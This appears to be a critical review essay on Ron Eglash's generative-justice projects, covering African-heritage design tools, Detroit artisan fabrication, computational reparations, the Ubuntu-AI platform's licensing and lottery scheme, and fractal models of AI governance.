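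This is a better comparison than most, because both groups studied the same topic on computers for the same amount of time. A significance test on students' scores can make chance an unlikely explanation, but with only two sections, it can't rule out that one was stronger to begin with or had a better week. The result also can't separate the effect of the African content from that of the software's quality, and a significance level doesn't measure how much more the students learned.

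Eglash also reports a 2015 study in Ghana that found a significant improvement over the existing teaching approach. Positive results in two countries are encouraging, though people who helped build the tools took part in both studies.

### Kente cloth and the case for automation

Ghana's handwoven kente cloth competes with factory imitations. In *Authente-Kente* (2020), Robinson, Eglash, Bennett and two colleagues used deep learning to tell the two apart. Deep learning trains a many-layered network on labeled examples until it can classify new ones. Eglash reports that the system can do this, but he gives no error rate.

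It is less clear who would gain from the system. An importer who wants real kente could avoid buying a fake, and some of the money would then reach weavers. But many people who buy a cheap imitation probably know what it is. The system also checks only how the cloth was made, not what the weaver was paid. A dealer could buy cloth cheaply, certify it and keep the markup, so the weavers would need some control over the certification.

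Eglash, Bennett and four colleagues made the wider argument in *Automation for the Artisanal Economy* (2019). People value handmade goods partly because a human made them, which gives artisans some "immunity" from losing their jobs to AI. The same technology could help them earn more and waste less, and artisanal work might even expand enough to replace some of the jobs that AI eliminates elsewhere. They describe this at three scales:

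- In the workshop, people and machines would share the work.
- In the local value chain, nearby businesses would supply one another.
- Across the wider economy, these local producers would form networks.

The argument about immunity is right about demand but barely addresses its size. Handmade goods take more labor, so they usually cost more, and people who have just lost their jobs can't easily afford them. Automation could also weaken the immunity, because buyers may not pay extra for a "handmade" shirt produced by a printer. Robinson and colleagues recognize this last problem and add that manufacturers design much automation for large operations. They mention the mechanical tomato harvester, which wiped out family farms too small to use it.

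### What the team built in Detroit

The team tried out these ideas in Detroit with a grant from the National Science Foundation. *Computational reparations as generative justice* reports 18 active participants, 12 women and 6 men, all African American. Most ran businesses of one or two people, in fields including clothing, hair, farming, food and solar installation. Each received $1,000, and the grant paid for the equipment they chose, installation and training.

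Participants used ordinary digital machines for local purposes. They made cookie cutters in adinkra shapes with 3D printers, etched wooden buttons with lasers and made steel wind chimes with a plasma cutter. A textile artisan wanted to project patterns straight onto cloth instead of tracing them from paper. The first projector, on the ceiling, was too dim. The second was so heavy that it needed an aluminum frame, which got in the way of long garments, so the artisan herself came up with mounting the projector on the wall. The team also built a "BatikBot" from old laser-cutter parts and an electric wax pen. The most developed work with hair took place outside Detroit, where a barber used one of the design tools to develop new hairstyles and to teach at a local high school.

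People who owned a machine did not always control how they could use it. The maker of one leading laser cutter warns that using any material but its own will void the warranty, and it requires users to send every image through its subscription web service. Artisans who wanted to etch scrap wood had to go against the manual. Many also worked in buildings with leaking roofs or poor wiring, which software could not fix.

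The largest project was a greenhouse at Detroit's African bead museum. Students at a workshop in Kumasi, Ghana, had modeled traditional buildings with curved ribs. The museum's director, Olayami Dabls, chose a variation on their design that looked like the "elbow beads" in his shop, which led to a line of jewelry that used copper from electronic waste. Local residents, some with disabilities that had limited their employment, were paid to learn construction on the job. The greenhouse grew food, indigo for dye and plants whose seeds serve as beads. Solar panels powered the greenhouse and the museum.

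Family First Solar, a Black-owned worker collective, installed another solar system at an urban farm called the JOY Project. During a long power outage soon afterward, neighbors went there to charge their phones and share food.

The team reports that free electricity, free lunches for staff and more visitors gave the museum "a significant financial benefit", but it gives no dollar amount. It also gives no sales figures for the most profitable product, a kit for growing your own African necklace. In the project's main statistical analysis, software sorted keywords from ten interviews, about 80,000 words in all, into 20 clusters, and a test showed that different artisans emphasized different topics (p = 0.02). Making things was by far the most common theme. This helps in choosing equipment, but the analysis didn't measure whether anyone earned more.

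### Computational reparations and algorithmic reparation

Eglash and his colleagues call the Detroit work "computational reparations". They chose the name in response to a proposal in *Algorithmic Reparation*, where Davis, Williams and Yang (2021) criticize fair machine learning, a field that tries to remove bias from automated decisions mathematically, and argue that fixing biased algorithms is not enough.

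*Algorithmic Reparation* cites as an example a hiring tool that Amazon began developing in 2014. Amazon left gender out of the data, but the tool learned from ten years of mostly male employment records. It marked down applicants who had gone to a women's college, and Amazon eventually abandoned it. Davis and her coauthors conclude that a neutral algorithm in an unequal society reproduces the inequality. They want algorithms to deliberately direct resources to people whom institutions have denied them, and they want some algorithms abolished.

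Eglash and his colleagues share the diagnosis but say that Davis and her coauthors leave open what form reparation should take. They argue against what they call top-down allocation, in which an algorithm hands out resources, because the next government could easily capture the algorithm. A right-wing administration, for example, could decide that white working-class men had suffered the most and have it reprogrammed to favor them. They also argue that an algorithm that has to keep making corrections for decades is treating a symptom. They would instead use computing to help people produce and keep value themselves, so that there is less to correct.

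The argument about capture is good, but it also applies to the Detroit project, since a new government can cancel a federal research grant as easily as it can rewrite an algorithm. A bank's lending model also reaches far more people than the Detroit project. It affects thousands of applicants this year, and a greenhouse does not help those it wrongly turns down. The two proposals address different harms, and a city could use both.

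### Three principles and the evidence for them

By 2025 the Detroit group had 20 business owners, and Robinson and colleagues had drawn three principles from the work and from other cases. They want these to guide the use of computing in community-based economies, where residents own the means of generating wealth:

- **Prefigurative:** the way people develop a technology should already look like the society they want. A project that aims at equality should include women and poor residents from the first meeting, and not add them later.
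- **Generative:** the technology should replace extraction with the cycles that generative justice calls for.
- **Solidarity:** it should support both individual freedom and mutual aid, at every scale and in areas such as housing and health.

Robinson and colleagues admit that the third is partly a restatement of the second. The first is the most useful to a designer because it rules out some tempting shortcuts. Helping a craftsperson open a shop on Etsy, for instance, brings in money now but makes the community more dependent on a company it doesn't own. The alternative, a platform the sellers own, takes years to build, and Robinson and colleagues point out that participants lose interest if the benefits are four years away.

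They conclude that computing "can and has fostered egalitarian community-based economies," but their results don't support the claim that it already has. They describe the advantages of digital fabrication as provisional, report fewer results for links between businesses, and offer only "some visions" for the city as a whole. They propose to measure progress mostly by interpreting interviews, looking for new opportunities for mutual aid and changes in where value leaks out. These are reasonable things to ask about, but the answers would be interpreted by a team that believes in the theory.

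The only measured gains are the learning gains in the classroom studies. Nobody has published income figures for the Detroit artisans from before and after the project. The project could hardly have increased ownership, because the team recruited people who already owned their businesses. These artisans had often given up better-paid careers for their work before the project, so it is hard to credit the technology with their enjoyment of it. The Detroit project does show that small producers can adapt industrial tools to their own purposes when somebody else pays for the tools.

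It is still uncertain whether the work can continue without that money. Two University of Michigan programs helped pay for the greenhouse, and a local grant is to provide solar-powered irrigation at six more farms. These contributions suggest that other funders like the idea, but they don't show that the projects can support themselves. The machines in the artisans' own shops have the best chance of lasting, because an owner can keep using a printer until it breaks, even after the researchers leave.

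Shared software is a harder case. Deeply Rooted, a food justice group, was running a delivery service for urban farms, and fees for web hosting, routing and banking had become a serious burden. The team has been developing a worker-owned replacement that would let drivers choose routes and fit their schedules around childcare. Somebody would still have to maintain the platform, and Robinson and colleagues call that labor their greatest limitation.

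## Community-owned AI: Ubuntu-AI and governance at several scales

Eglash's group sees the same problem of ownership in AI, on a much larger scale. Nayebare, Eglash and colleagues (2023), in *Interim Report for Ubuntu-AI*, argue that AI threatens to extract all three kinds of value. AI has a giant carbon footprint. AI companies rely on badly paid workers to write test questions and score the answers, and some of the material can harm them psychologically. The companies also take pictures and text from the people who made them, without permission or payment.

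Copying a picture is different from depleting a field, because the artist still has the picture. By Eglash's definition, copying counts as extraction only if it leaves artists less able to keep working. This can happen because, as Eglash, Nayebare and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI governance through fractal scaling*, an image generator can compete for the same customers as the artists whose work trained it.

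Nayebare and colleagues use the term "AI double bind" for the choice artists face between giving their data to AI companies for nothing and withholding it, which leaves them unknown to people who learn about art through AI. When they asked an AI-driven website for sample questions about African art, almost all the questions were about Europe, such as when African art began to influence Picasso.

One query in 2023 can't show how large the problem is. Many chatbots now also search the web, so a maker can appear in an answer without being in the training data. But this works only if the maker lets the AI company's software read their site, which is a milder form of the same choice.

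### The design of Ubuntu-AI

OpenAI funded the group's attempt to resolve this dilemma. In 2023 its "Democratic Inputs to AI" program gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to take part in decisions about AI. *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?* (Moats and Ganguly, 2024) found that nearly all the teams built variations on Pol.is, a platform where people vote on each other's statements and software looks for points of agreement. OpenAI had asked for methods that could scale and required experiments with at least 500 people.

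Eglash's team did something else. In the University of Michigan's article *Ubuntu-AI*, he recalls that OpenAI wanted deliberation on matters such as which questions an AI should refuse. The team proposed to democratize the economics of AI instead, and OpenAI agreed. The platform takes its name from ubuntu, an African philosophy that people often summarize as "I am because we are". Micheal Nayebare, a doctoral student at Michigan who comes from Uganda, wrote the code. The 2023 plan had seven steps:

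1. Local organizations, such as artists' associations and textile guilds, invite creators and vouch for them.
2. Each creator uploads an image of a work and describes how and why they made it.
3. The creator adds test prompts, meaning questions that should lead an AI to the work, such as which plants make the dyes for adinkra cloth.
4. Any AI company that wants the whole collection pays into a fund.
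5. A weekly lottery distributes the fund to the contributors.
6. Members of the public can click on an image to buy from the maker, or to ask for a license or a live demonstration.
7. Ownership and governance eventually pass to the contributors.

Writing test prompts is normally dull, low-paid work, but a dyer has a good reason to want an AI to answer questions about dye correctly, and also a reason to write questions that favor one workshop over another. Nayebare and colleagues expect some contributors to game the system and call this "a good problem to have", since it comes from giving people control. They would let contributors decide whether entries need outside verification, as Wikipedia's do.

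For licensing, the team favors neural style transfer, a technique that redraws one image in the style of another. If a user combined a photograph of a building with one of a Ghanaian basket, it would be obvious which basket maker to pay. The lottery was for cases where a company trains a model on thousands of images at once and it is hard to tell how much each one contributed.

### What the lottery does

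The team set aside $40,000 of the OpenAI grant, enough to pay $1,000 to an "artist of the week", chosen by lottery, for 40 weeks. They chose a lottery because data is worth little to a company except in bulk. If 40,000 people contributed, equal shares would be $1 each, which wouldn't cover the cost of sending the money.

A lottery doesn't increase the average payment. A contributor with one ticket in each of the 40 draws has a 1 in 40,000 chance of winning $1,000 each time, so the expected return is 40 × (1/40,000) × $1,000 = $1. But the lottery gives up to 40 people a sum they can use, and everyone else gets nothing. The team also planned to let groups bundle their tickets. A group of 100 would win 100 times as often as a single contributor, and each member would get $10 per win, so the expected return per person would still be $1.

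In practice the platform has been much smaller, with 400 contributors by Michigan's count. Equal shares of the same fund would have given each of them $100, which is well worth sending. The project would need the lottery only if it grew a hundredfold and the companies' payments did not grow with it. Lawsuits have produced far larger sums. Anthropic, for example, agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, though a settlement gives authors no control over later models.

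### What has happened since 2023

Nayebare and colleagues now report on the project's page, *Ubuntu-AI*, that they used the OpenAI grant to pay artisans for taking part and have distributed over $40,000. They no longer mention a lottery or payments by AI companies, though both still appear on co-author Ussen Kimanuka's page, *Ubuntu-AI: AI for African Creatives*.

The 400 contributors come from Nigeria, Ghana, Uganda, South Africa, Kenya, Namibia and Côte d'Ivoire. They have registered images and texts, and visitors can negotiate a price for a product or a license. In one early test, the researchers combined a licensed artwork with a photograph of a project partner in Detroit to produce a portrait of him in a style based on traditional Ethiopian art. Neither the project nor the university gives a figure for sales or license fees.

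Neither account gives evidence that an AI company has paid for access to the collection. OpenAI's money was a research grant. Neither account reports a model trained on the collection or results from the contributors' test prompts. Governance has not passed to the contributors. The project's page still describes discussion forums as coming soon and deliberation software as coming eventually, in the same words as in 2023.

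Eglash and colleagues themselves suggest why companies might not pay. Large companies can afford huge image archives, and OpenAI has made licensing agreements with Shutterstock and the Associated Press. Four hundred artists have little to bargain with, unless their descriptions of materials and methods prove valuable for training. The platform also displays the works publicly to help the artists sell them, so a company could copy them without asking.

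By 2024 the group was focusing more on licensing individual images. Eglash and colleagues write that "data dividends", which pay people for their data, tend to bring meager returns, and that art is more than data. Shipping finished goods from Africa to the United States was also unattractive because it emits a lot of carbon and uses up much of the profit.

This led to a second project, supported by a University of Michigan research grant. Six undergraduates and six Detroit artisans will work with African artists, using style transfer to put licensed designs on products the Detroit artisans make. Eglash suggests the slogan "designed in Africa, made in Detroit". The plan would save on shipping, but it would also separate design from making, a separation Eglash disliked in Silicon Valley. An African weaver would be paid a license fee for a pattern but would lose the work of weaving it. The weaver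 may still be better off if the Detroit buyers would never have ordered the original cloth, but the group would need sales figures from both the African artists and the Detroit artisans to find out.

### A tool for scraps

The group has also moved from collecting data toward building tools for artisans. In 2025 Eglash, Bennett, Robinson and Nayebare published a chapter on Ubuntu-AI in *Oxford Intersections: AI in Society*, which the Center for Generative Justice lists under the subtitle "Machine Learning for Regenerative Design Ecologies". The main new tool helps artisans with upcycling, or making new products from waste. An artisan uploads a picture of scraps and asks for a design, such as a flower-shaped bag.

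According to the Center for Generative Justice's *UPCY*, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E first translates the scraps into words. It has a word for leopard print, so that pattern appears in the finished jacket, but the two patterns it has no word for are lost. The latest version of UPCY instead uses a language model for the jacket's structure and a separate style-transfer program to apply the actual patterns.

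This is a sensible solution to a real problem. The Center says that UPCY meets artisans' image needs better than DALL-E does, but it supports this with one picture of a jacket from each. DALL-E is also a weak baseline, since many newer image generators accept pictures as input.

The Center adds that a "grassroots collective" owns UPCY. *Iterative GUI Designs for the Progression of Artisanal Businesses*, a Michigan student project in the UROP Symposium, describes the upcycling tool as running on the worker-owned platform Artisanal Futures so that profits return to the community. If artisans can vote on how the tool develops and share in any income, UPCY is closer to Eglash's principle than Ubuntu-AI. The Center doesn't explain how the collective makes decisions or who pays for the computing.

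### OpenAI's money and the meaning of ubuntu

Ubuntu-AI's dependence on OpenAI is awkward for a project against extraction by AI companies. The only payments to contributors that the group has given a figure for came from OpenAI, and they were a one-time expense for the company. In the group's defense, OpenAI let the team change the subject of the research, and anyone can reuse the open-source code without OpenAI's help. But when somebody asked for an African American version, the team had to look for another grant. Moats and Ganguly, who praise Ubuntu-AI for building a small model around a particular community, conclude that public participation in AI should not depend on AI companies alone.

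Another objection is that a lottery is a strange way to practice ubuntu. Nayebare and colleagues concede that it sounds "depersonalized and individualized", but reply that people often practice ubuntu by pooling resources, and that the lottery is only one feature of the platform. They cite research on rotating savings groups, in which members pay into a common pot and take turns receiving it. The comparison is imperfect because every member of a savings group gets a turn, while a lottery with 400 contributors and 40 prizes would leave at least 360 people with nothing.

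Abeba Birhane and Sabelo Mhlambi proposed ubuntu as a principle for AI before Eglash's group used the name, and the idea has since become common in AI ethics. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) calls much of the work on ubuntu and trust in AI "somewhat superficial". In *Beyond a buzzword* (2025), Anye Nyamnjoh finds that many papers list the harms of AI and introduce ubuntu as a philosophy of care and solidarity, but don't show how it would lead to different decisions.

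Ubuntu-AI does better than that, since it is at least a working website with payments. But most of its design follows from generative justice, which Eglash defined in 2016 without relying on ubuntu. The team connects ubuntu to generative justice by treating "relational" as the opposite of "alienated". The fund, the licenses and the plan to hand over control could all have stayed the same under another name.

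Nyamnjoh also describes cases where ubuntu does change the analysis, including one directly relevant to the platform. Data about one person often affects others, so on a relational view one individual's consent isn't enough to justify collecting it. Traditional designs raise the same problem, since a weaver who uploads a kente pattern and licenses it to a company may be selling something that generations of other weavers developed. Eglash's group asks elders as well as artisans for permission when it builds classroom tools. For Ubuntu-AI, local organizations check that contributors are authentic, but Nayebare and colleagues don't describe any way for a community to refuse a license that one of its members wants to sell. Adding one would be a good answer to Nyamnjoh's question.

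### Global rights and local ownership

A community-owned AI could still tell people that education is harmful to women. Eglash and colleagues think any AI asked whether it is harmful should answer "no", wherever the system is and whoever owns it. They also think that good global rules about AI's answers will not protect anyone's job or land if a few corporations or authoritarian states own all the AI. They therefore want universal rights to apply globally while communities and workers own AI locally.

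Their model is a tree, which is roughly a fractal, a shape that repeats a similar pattern at smaller and smaller scales. The trunk changes slowly while the twigs change quickly, so the tree is both stable and adaptable. Similarly, in American law, the constitution is hard to amend, state laws change more often, and local ordinances can change overnight. But mistakes in the trunk last a long time. The United States did not abolish slavery until 1865, after local abolitionists had pushed for change.

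Eglash and colleagues then put a number on the pattern. In their example, each branch splits into two, and each new branch is 0.6 times as long as the one before. Volume depends on the cube of length, so a new branch has 0.6³, or about 0.22, of the volume of its parent. The two together have 0.44. Moving up one level therefore multiplies the volume of a single branch by 0.22 and the total volume of all the branches by 0.44. The scaling exponent β relates these two rates:

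β = ln 0.44 / ln 0.22 ≈ 0.54

A formula from the study of signals turns the exponent into an estimate of the fractal dimension:

*D* = (2 − β) / 2 = (2 − 0.54) / 2 = 0.73

The same calculation gives a higher dimension for trees with more branching, about 0.86 for three branches at each split and 0.95 for four. Eglash and colleagues present the tree with two branches at each split as unhealthily sparse, the one with three as healthy and the one with four as overgrown. Yet they write that most healthy trees have about half their volume in the trunk. Over the six levels in their model, the "sparse" tree has 57% of its volume in the trunk and the "healthy" one only 38%, so the sparse tree fits their standard better.

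### From trees to conversations

An online discussion also forms a tree, with replies branching off from comments. Eglash and colleagues weight each comment by the replies that followed from it, multiplying by 1.1 for each one. A comment that led to four replies has a weight of 1.1⁴, or about 1.5. For a short conversation they made up, they found an exponent of 0.78 and calculated a dimension of 0.61. They suggest that a moderator could take a low dimension as a sign that a discussion is dying out, and a high one as a sign that it is breaking up into endless disputes.

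They admit that the number can't be interpreted until researchers establish a norm from real conversations, and that they chose a multiplier of 1.1 to make their diagram easy to read. A different multiplier would give a different dimension. The real deliberations collected by the other teams in OpenAI's program would have been a good place to start, but the paper contains no measurements of them.

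Existing communities offer only indirect evidence that a fractal structure helps people govern themselves. Eglash and colleagues cite research showing that Wikipedia's discussion pages have treelike structures, and that its scaling patterns differ between small and large scales. They attribute the lower small-scale dimensions of the Polish and Italian editions, for example, to standardized templates. A study of open-source software found that programs with a very high fractal dimension tended to have more bugs, but this concerns the structure of the code, not how the programmers govern themselves. The Wikipedia findings do concern a community that largely runs itself, but they don't show that its fractal structure is the reason it works.

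A healthy range for fractal dimension makes sense in medicine because doctors can measure health separately. Lung disease can close off the smallest air passages, which lowers the fractal dimension of an X-ray, and doctors can confirm that the patient is short of breath. Nobody has an equally clear test for fair deliberation. A discussion's fractal dimension doesn't show who was missing or whether anyone acted on the result, so a debate among landlords about their tenants' rents could have an ideal dimension without including any tenants. If researchers found that discussions in a certain range usually led to decisions that people on all sides accepted, a dimension outside that range could be a useful warning sign, but researchers would still have to test for fairness separately.

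Eglash and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They warn against the "magic fix" of assuming that anything fractal is democratic, since an authoritarian hierarchy can have the same shape at every level. They judge a structure by whether it grew from the bottom up. That criterion seems right, but the fractal dimension doesn't measure how a structure grew.

Their argument for local ownership is stronger without the fractals. They ask whether a big company could get the same benefits by letting its workers manage themselves, and answer that "flat" management often goes with hostility to unions and less secure jobs. Worker-owned platforms, by contrast, have been less extractive and have created new opportunities for vulnerable gig workers.

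The proposal leaves open who decides what counts as universal. Eglash and colleagues recall that in 1947, a year before the United Nations adopted its declaration of human rights, the American Anthropological Association refused to endorse a universal list because it feared that Western nations would impose their own morality. Eglash and colleagues value both universal rights and this objection to them, and want global principles to "bubble up" from communities that own their AI. But communities might not agree that women should be educated. Someone would then have to overrule them, and the paper gives no procedure for that.

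### What the group says about alignment

In AI research, alignment means getting a system to act on the goals or values that people intend it to have. Eglash's group says little about it. In 2023, Nayebare and colleagues hoped that giving makers their own AI tools would connect innovation to liberation "far beyond the ways that mere 'alignment' implies". A year later, Eglash and colleagues warned that powerful AI controlled by a few corporations or autocratic states would be dangerous because its alignment would not be democratic. They added that a society that lets AI's owners control the extraction of value "need not bother" deliberating about what AI should say.

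This is a reasonable warning about whose values an AI will serve. It doesn't address whether developers can make an AI reliably follow anyone's values, a problem a cooperative would face as much as a corporation. "Need not bother" also goes too far, because people who own no part of an AI company still benefit if its chatbot gives them accurate information about vaccines.
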